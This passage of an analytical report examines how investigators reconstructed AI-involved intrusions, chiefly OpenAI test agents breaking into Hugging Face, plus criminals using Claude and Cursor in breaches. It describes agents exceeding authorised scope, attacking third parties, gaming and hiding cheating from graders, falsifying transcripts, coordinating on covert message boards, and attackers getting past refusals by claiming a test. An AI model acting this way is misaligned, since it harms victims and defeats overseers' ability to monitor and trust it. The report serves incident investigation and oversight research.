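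A second company, Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, examined part of the material. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, mostly AI-generated scripts, from an intrusion at the water utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos found that the attacker had significantly compromised the utility's office network. It also found that OpenAI's models had processed collected data, which supports Gambit's account. Claude identified a system connected to the industrial controls as a promising target and tried to log in, without success. Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the controls. An investigator with only Claude's assessment of the target might have feared a much worse outcome.

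Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned accounts. These responses are good evidence that the conversations were genuine, but several of the supposed victims disputed the breaches. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco said the attack had affected only federal networks. SC Media reports that the federal tax authority also dismissed the breach.

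An agency might deny a breach to avoid embarrassment, or because its logs were too poor to reveal one. Claude might also have exaggerated what it had accessed. The conversations can't show which explanation is right. Samples of the stolen data would be better evidence, since an agency could compare them with its own records. Complete logs from the agency's systems would be better still.

The conversations could also lead an investigator to count too few victims. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Gambit found the attacker had broken into several of the organisations manually. If the attacker never mentioned those break-ins to an AI model, neither provider's records would contain them.

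### Later finds, and how investigators checked them

Outsiders have since recovered several more sets of attackers' AI records. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who copied AI agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion and downloaded the attacker's entire working directory, including session logs of the kind that coding agents leave on a developer's laptop. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes records that the security company SOCRadar found on seven exposed servers.

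All of these attackers made mistakes that exposed their records. A more careful attacker's conversations might be available only from the provider, so investigators can't rely on exposed records as a substitute for the provider's cooperation.

Journalists were able to check Gambit's discovery of 28 chat sessions between a ransomware gang called Aur0ra and the AI coding assistant Cursor, which was running one of Anthropic's models. Gambit didn't name the victims, but Satter, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, identified six from chats that were still online. None responded to requests for comment. In one chat the agent wrote that it had connected to a company's network, but Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins or whether the gang had taken data every time. The gang's website for leaked data also listed at least one victim, which is some evidence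 from outside the chats, although the gang controlled the site too.

The Aur0ra chats also contain evidence about why the agent cooperated. In one log, its reasoning included the sentence "This is a test environment, so it is legal", which Gambit interpreted as the gang's cover story overriding the safeguards. The agent's behaviour is stronger evidence for this interpretation than its stated reasoning. It refused a handful of requests, but the hacker almost always got past the refusal by starting a new conversation and stressing that the hacking was part of a test. This resembles the re-run that Anthropic could have done, but it is less controlled because starting a new conversation may itself have made a difference.

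Gambit's investigators explained how they weighed an AI's claims in a later case, a campaign against hundreds of online retailers. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) lists three sources of evidence: stolen data and tools on the attacker's server, malicious code that Gambit could verify on victims' websites, and the attacker's logs together with the AI agents' own claims. Sela warns that the AI claims may be inaccurate. But the first two sources had confirmed many of the claims that investigators could check, so where they had no better evidence, they relied on the AI claims in combination with logged responses from victims' servers.

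This is a reasonable approach, but it probably makes the AI's claims look more reliable than they are. A real theft is likely to leave stolen data on the attacker's server, where investigators can confirm it, but a fabricated one leaves nothing to find. False claims therefore tend to end up among those nobody could check.

Sela's team also lacked some of the records. The attacker had launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September 2026, but only 48 were still on the server for the investigators to analyse. Providers' records might have filled some gaps, but no single model developer had all of them. The attacker used Claude to direct the campaign and other developers' models for the vulnerability scans and automated break-ins, so Anthropic's records alone would have left out much of the attack.

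## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: the victim's records and OpenAI's

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies investigated and published what they found, so readers can compare the victim's reconstruction of the attack with the provider's. By contrast, outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the espionage case, and several of the supposed victims in Mexico disputed the breaches.

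The agents were running in a test called ExploitGym rather than in a product. OpenAI was using the test to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran without the safety filters, system prompts and automatic review that protect its customers. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its normal system prompt and agent software could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer. A deployed product's logs would therefore probably contain far fewer such actions and more blocked ones.

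The case also makes provider records look more complete than they usually would be. OpenAI ran the model, the agents' software and the machines they worked on, so no separate deployer held part of the evidence. OpenAI had the agents' full reasoning as well.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. The company reported that an autonomous agent system had got into its data-processing servers, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

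Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It used AI agents to build a timeline from it, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

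If a model unscrambles a command, an investigator can check whether the result is working code and whether the server's logs contain the same command at the same time. Classifying an action as a decoy is harder to check because it is a judgement, and a mistake could remove a real theft from the list of damage.

### How the companies found the connection

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving an internal package server, which supplied software to the test machines. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run, but at first they had no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

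On 20 July, an artifact from an earlier ExploitGym run led OpenAI to an account on an outside storage service, which its report calls Organization 1. The agents had used a user's leaked credential to store files in this account during their attacks. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in on its own systems. Willison (2026) describes this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

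Hugging Face then reported two more matches. It had seen the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation.

The credentials were the weakest of these matches, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI's report concludes only that this match made a shared incident possible. The hostname and the storage account are better evidence. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to refer to OpenAI's package server, and OpenAI's agents were using the storage account from 9 to 13 July, the same days as the attack on Hugging Face.

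Neither company had made the connection on its own. Hugging Face either hadn't noticed the hostname by 16 July or hadn't realised what it meant. OpenAI's failure is more surprising, because its transcripts included an agent's reasoning from during the intrusion that read "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". A search of the ExploitGym transcripts for Hugging Face's name would probably have revealed the link on the day of the disclosure.

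OpenAI used software to monitor the reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a summary published with the technical report, estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The records were complete enough to identify the attacker, but nobody had examined them for that purpose.

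The storage account happened to give the victim and the provider something distinctive that both could find in their own records, which is roughly what the canary proposed by Chocron and colleagues would do by design. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The recovered actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

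Much of the detail came from a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, that belonged to neither company. A customer of the cloud service Modal had set it up, and the agents had taken it over and used it as a base for the whole campaign. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. Its investigators worked out which commands the agents had run and matched them to records from Hugging Face's own servers.

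Matching the logs matters because a command in the sandbox's log might have failed when it reached Hugging Face, and an entry in a server's log might have come from an ordinary user. If both logs show the same command at the same time, an investigator can be fairly confident that the agents sent it and that it arrived.

The total of 17,600 is a minimum because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs. The agents had also split up and encrypted many of the scripts they sent. Hugging Face deciphered "most" of them with the help of GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models. For the rest, investigators might know when a script arrived but not what it was meant to do.

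noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day:

| Date in July (UTC) | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

The peak on 11 July fits OpenAI's account, in which the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers that day. The same event could have different dates in the two timelines, though, because Hugging Face uses UTC and the timeline in OpenAI's summary gives no time zone. For example, 02:28 UTC on 9 July was still the evening of 8 July in California.

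The two accounts are also not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to the 27 July reconstruction, so its agreement with OpenAI's later report is weaker evidence. The 16 July disclosure doesn't have this problem. It described an attacker moving through internal systems over a weekend, which is consistent with OpenAI's report placing the main expansion on 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and Sunday.

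Hugging Face could only infer the motive. It believed the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym by stealing the solutions. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. This is reasonable evidence, because an intruder who wanted customer data in general would probably have taken a wider selection. But by then Hugging Face also knew that the agents were being tested on ExploitGym. On 16 July, before it knew this, it had offered no motive.

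### What OpenAI's report could add

OpenAI could identify the models involved. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Less of it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sold to customers. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, another copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models.

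Dividing the work in this way from Hugging Face's logs would be difficult. The agents shared stolen credentials, so a credential in the logs would not show which agent or model had used it. The summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction refers to a single agent, but OpenAI's records showed that many agents, in separate evaluation runs, had left each other messages on the package server.

They also revealed two months of earlier activity:

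- **8 May:** During a training run, an agent with no internet access tried to reach some online files. It failed, but wrote a file to the package server in the process.
- **12 May:** An agent in another run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and began to reply.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the package server. Around this time, an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access.
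- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and later rebuilt it, which cleared the message board.
- **8 July:** A day after the evaluations resumed, agents regained internet access and built a new message board.
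- **10 July:** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.

OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some of these early signals. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although others at the company had seen it in May.

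The transcripts also gave OpenAI much better evidence about the agents' motives. They support Hugging Face's view that the agents were looking for solutions, but they also show that many agents had already had the correct answer to their task for days, which Hugging Face could hardly have guessed. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and code online, and in their reasoning they treated the answer as insufficient because the public version of the grader also checked how an agent had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra attacks did not raise the agents' scores.

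Other agents had drifted from the test. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, meaning work for the group of agents instead of its own task. So Hugging Face was right about how the intrusion began, but its word "entire" was too strong.

OpenAI also compared the tasks that agents discussed on the message board with the tasks its models could solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board. This suggests that agents looked for other routes when they were stuck. Some of the difference may be due to time, because an agent that solves its task can stop, while a stuck one keeps working and is more likely to come across the board. OpenAI did find that agents with larger reasoning budgets used the board more.

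OpenAI chose which reasoning to quote, but METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, conducted their own review of the agents' behaviour.

The two sets of records compare as follows:

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | Its server logs and some agent logs from the Modal sandbox | Transcripts of training and evaluation runs, security alerts, and files from the package server and storage account |
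| Period covered | 9–13 July | From 8 May to the response in July |
| Model responsible | Unknown on 16 July | Mostly an internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Actions against Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered, with most encrypted scripts deciphered | Linked to particular models and runs |
| Effects on Hugging Face | Direct evidence from the affected servers | What the agents received or sent elsewhere |
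| Effects on OpenAI | None of its own | Direct evidence |
| Motive | Inferred from what the agents took | Reasoning and messages between agents |

The row on effects is less clear-cut than the others because the provider's report includes a fact about the victim's systems. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and that the confirmed number rose as affected servers sent results back to the agents. A count made that way would miss any server that ran the code but sent nothing back, and only Hugging Face's logs could correct it.

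OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue their tasks in ways their developer didn't intend. This changed which records were relevant. Investigators can trace a break-in through logins and network traffic, but OpenAI had to go back through months of reasoning and training runs to explain why its agents had attempted one.

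### When a report finds "no evidence"

OpenAI words several of its findings as an absence of evidence. Three of them are important for judging how far the damage spread:

1. On 26 May, agents used six leaked Hugging Face access tokens to create a repository and a small web application. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July incident.
2. In July, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package server with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run it.
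3. OpenAI has not identified evidence of harm to Organization 1's data or systems beyond the use of one customer's account.

The strength of such a finding depends on how likely the records were to contain evidence if the event had happened. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that another machine downloaded the replaced image. The same report that no download was found in the logs would lower that probability to about 5% if the logs would capture 95% of downloads, but only to about 44% if they would capture 20%.

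The records here may be incomplete. The agents had administrator access to the package server, so they might have been able to interfere with its records. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines during its response, which would have destroyed any evidence that responders had not already copied. However, the replaced image would have run only if OpenAI had created or restarted a particular kind of test machine, so it may have had few chances to run.

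OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. It reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reached its graders or monitors. Successful attempts would be the hardest to observe, but the models wrote about these deceptions very openly in their reasoning, which gave OpenAI a second way to find them.

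Dubach calls such results "bounded findings" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. For example, even if the reviewed logs contain no sign of a bulk download, data may have left by a route those logs did not cover.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face made a stronger claim about its published software than about its public models and datasets. It had found "no evidence of tampering" with the models and datasets, but said it had verified that its packages and software images were clean. The disclosure doesn't describe how. One way is to compare each package's hash with that of a trusted copy. A match would rule out tampering with that package even if every access log had been lost.

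### The activity in May

According to OpenAI's report, on 13 May an agent in a training run needed a missing protein database file, suspected that the file had come from Hugging Face, and used a leaked user token to look for it there.

In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had also broken into two Hugging Face user accounts that day and used them to send malformed files to the company's servers. This looked like reconnaissance, an attempt to learn how the servers worked and where they were weak. There was no evidence that it had led to a breach at that stage. Claims Journal carried Satter's Reuters story as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), and Li Jia's *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face* gives a detailed account in Chinese.

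An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had already disclosed the events of 13 May and had privately notified Hugging Face. OpenAI's report did disclose the date and the use of a leaked token, but it describes one token and a search for a file, whereas the researcher described two accounts and apparent probing of the servers. Someone who had read only the report would have thought the agent's behaviour much less serious than the researcher's account suggests.

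Two outside experts, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, thought the activity fitted what was known about OpenAI's agents. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than the hostname and storage account that linked the July investigations. But OpenAI also reported that one of its agents was on Hugging Face that day, so the attribution is fairly safe.

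Wiedermann-Moeller argued that if OpenAI had spotted the probing in May, it might have prevented the larger attack. The agents in May probably ran on a different model, since OpenAI began training its "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to Willison's timeline. An early investigation could still have helped by prompting OpenAI to close the agents' routes to the internet and to each other.

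The change of model also complicates the "no evidence" finding about 26 May. OpenAI notes that this activity came from an unrelated research workload, so perhaps no credential or run connected it to July. But the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the original board and internet access were available, so they could have learned from earlier agents' discoveries without leaving a shared identifier. To test for that connection, OpenAI would have to examine what the July model encountered during training.

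### Traces on public websites

Later in September, outsiders found a third set of records. The agents had used a public link-shortening service to store their scripts in fragments, with each link leading to the next. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how researchers followed the links and reassembled more than 80,000 scripts. Hugging Face confirmed that the scripts matched material from its own investigation and considered them duplicates. It already knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it didn't know about this list of links, which had been public for over two months.

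The 80,000 scripts can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's 17,600 actions, because an agent may have prepared a script that never ran, and at least one script concerned OpenAI's package server. The scripts are useful mainly because outsiders can examine them, although the researchers removed credentials, user data and details of Hugging Face's systems from the public version.

The researchers say that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test and tried to delete evidence of their exploits. OpenAI had already disclosed in its August report that agents accessed Hugging Face's messaging platform, though not what they searched for. The researchers' claim that none of the details in their investigation had been public is therefore too strong.

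OpenAI was still finding other affected organisations when the scripts came out. Li Jia's article cites two people familiar with an incident at RubyGems, a software package repository, who said that OpenAI's staff learned their agents might have been involved only after the Nightingale Collective made it public. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company had notified dozens of third parties by late September and was still reviewing past activity. On 25 September, OpenAI added that agents in its research environment had also sent training and evaluation data to outside services.

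## The outside review of OpenAI's agent transcripts

Three outsiders read the agents' reasoning in OpenAI's transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had the kind of evidence Jen Easterly had asked Anthropic for after the espionage case.

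The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board that the agents had set up on OpenAI's package server. The board's 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

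The reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but the reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so the reviewers could not re-run the incident on that model with one input changed.

OpenAI set the period for the review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the reviewers. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. Almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later.

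### Who took part, and why

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not have counted the attacking agents from its own logs, because they shared stolen credentials.

The board alone would not have been enough either, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages so that others could check who had written them. The reviewers could instead search the transcripts for the action that had produced each message. They found that a name on the board usually belonged to only one agent.

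Tracing messages in this way also showed who had started a piece of work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 transcripts the reviewers picked at random, nine included assignments that came from this agent, directly or through others. Someone with only one of those nine transcripts might see the latest request but not its origin. Pustozerova and colleagues wanted investigators to have the chain of delegation that connects the two.

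To find out why agents joined the attack, the reviewers had AI models read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
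| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because of the grader, and about 30 mainly for solutions or earlier attempts. This weakens Hugging Face's view that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted to keep the grader from noticing that they had cheated. An agent with either motive might have opened the same datasets.

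The reviewers told Fortune that learning how the grader worked was "the main reason" for the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because the reviewers had not had time to check the classifications carefully and thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

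The transcripts are better evidence that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but that the agent should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The reviewers also had every transcript searched for agents that considered alerting a human. The search found between three and six, none of which did so, and a server log could not have shown that they had considered it.

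Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report left out both the prompt it gave the agents and the messages they left each other. The review filled part of this gap by reproducing many of the messages and describing the instructions. The instructions told each agent to use one particular vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach.

### How much the transcripts covered

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the reviewers asked for broader data. It had selected these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, so the set could easily have left out anything OpenAI didn't yet know about. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day.

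On their second visit, the reviewers tested how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Some writers were probably in the transcript set but hard to find, so the reviewers and OpenAI estimated its coverage at about 30%.

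On 3 August, the reviewers proposed a broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI initially chose to go ahead without the broader set. After the tests, it invited the reviewers back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for the name of the message board. These transcripts overlapped with the earlier set.

The reviewers then repeated their test on the combined set:

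| Result | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The estimate is reasonable, but with a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%. Their more detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it may count one message twice.

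Some of the missing activity was lost when an agent's machine reset, which removed the latest part of its transcript. Other transcripts stopped early. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent affected by such a reset. It later found them on the board and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. With only the transcript, the reviewers would have had no record of the agent writing them.

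The test measured coverage of one message board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package server, but agents also exchanged files on outside services and through Hugging Face itself. The search for the board's name would have missed any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The figure of 700 is therefore best read as the number of board users who joined the attack.

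The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. They gave only approximate start and end times for each run. The reviewers estimated the missing times by finding points where an agent saw the time, for example in a web server's reply, and spacing the actions between those points evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and then saw 14:20 ten steps later, its fifth step would be timed at 14:10.

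To check this method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test was weighted towards stretches where the agent saw the time often. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to order the main events, but not to determine which of two agents acted first when they acted seconds apart.

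### Records that the agents could change

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the reviewers found was a small, obvious test. The reviewers looked for subtler falsification and found none, but a skilful enough change might leave no sign in the transcript.

The outside reviewers could read the agents' full reasoning, an advantage most investigators would lack. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explained that the agents had not altered their reasoning, so a reader could see an agent planning a false entry just before it appeared. A deployer normally gets at most a summary of the reasoning and could miss the plan.

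The finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that reached its graders or monitors. Perhaps the graders and monitors used other logs, or OpenAI was referring only to attempts to erase earlier entries. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the discrepancy.

If an agent can alter its own record, investigators need a copy that the agent can't reach. Ideally, a separate system would record each action as it happens, because a copy made later could contain the same false entries. Hugging Face's server logs can provide such a record of commands that reached its servers, but not of what agents did on their own test machines.

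The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran the package server. The reviewers saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages in the transcripts they had, and thought it unlikely that anyone had significantly altered the board. But they had no transcripts from the days just before OpenAI made the copy.

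### AI readers and their mistakes

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than the three reviewers could read in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewers' agents searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

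The readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified transcripts missed at least one, from the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably above 7%.

The results also depended on how the reviewers worded the task. With a narrow definition, the readers found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the grader.

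Bias is harder to correct. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second AI reader to look again, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly on the grounds that other agents on the board had approved the change.

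To check the work, the reviewers read many messages themselves, along with parts of transcripts, some chosen at random. After each search, they had another reader examine the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, sometimes going back to the full transcript. They used the tests of coverage and timing to check two important results against other data. But they did not have time to read much of the output from some searches, including those on team structures and on evading security checks.

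The reviewers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it. They also used GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, to sort messages by topic. A model from a different developer would have been a useful check, since it would be less likely to share the OpenAI models' biases.

The reviewers thought that a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) described the incident as a real-world test of whether people could use AI to counter a rogue AI, and judged that the idea "came up short", which is too harsh as a verdict on reading logs. The reviewers' counts of messages and agents are fairly safe because other data supports them, but their findings about motives and deception depend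 much more on the readers' judgement. Nobody has a correct account of the incident to check that judgement against, so measuring the readers' error rate would take an experiment with a known answer.

### How independent was it?

OpenAI agreed that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the review. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the reviewers' private report to OpenAI, so the reviewers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and how often the agents' machines reset. The reviewers state at the start that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

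These terms had also applied to an earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. METR (2025) disclosed that it did that review under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics objected to the arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage was already gone and the investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, argued that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. He wanted dozens of people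 with no such relationship to have as much time and access as they needed.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede Krueger's point. They write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment beyond the free credits. They add that OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data when asked, and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

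The review itself gives some support to the reviewers' defence, because it discloses that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts covered only about 30% of the attack. A reviewer anxious to please the company might have left that out. Wildeford's comparison is also a little unfair, since OpenAI locked the main model away rather than destroying it and let the reviewers stay for six days instead of two.

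The criticism of the scope is stronger, and METR's own standards support it. In July, before the review began, METR had set out what a full investigation of such an incident would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The review met only part of this:

| What METR proposed | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
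| Complete transcripts | Most activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The review's end date of 13 July also limited what it could find. The technology newsletter Platformer noted that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July, which the reviewers could not examine and OpenAI's report barely discusses. Some of the review's conclusions may hold only up to 13 July. For example, the reviewers never saw agents succeed in substituting easier programs for the ones they had to attack. But in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra said that agents running a different model apparently found the old message board on 19 July, built on the earlier work and succeeded.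 She knew this only from OpenAI's report.

The reviewers also could not ask whether the intrusion was part of a wider pattern. Less than two weeks after they published, Nolan reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as another message board, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

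## Experiments in reconstructing agent incidents from saved logs

Researchers who stage or rebuild an incident can check their findings against a correct account of it, which the METR and Redwood reviewers lacked. Three studies from late 2026 took this approach. One tested findings about the source of a value, another about the point where malicious content got in, and the third about the cause of the harm.

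### The source of a value

In the joinery payment, the account number ending in 4471 might appear in both the invoice and an old email. If the agent cites its source only with a label such as "in-3", an investigator can't tell which of the two it cited without a record of what the label referred to. Evidence binding means preserving that link between an identifier and one exact record.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* tests what happens when the link is missing. The researchers had saved sessions from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank where AI agents do tasks such as paying bills. They had asked the agents to explain each action and list the inputs behind it. They took 64 cases from these sessions, each with one action and one value, such as an account number. They gave the saved evidence to two AI readers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and asked which earlier records contained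 the value and which of those the agent had cited.

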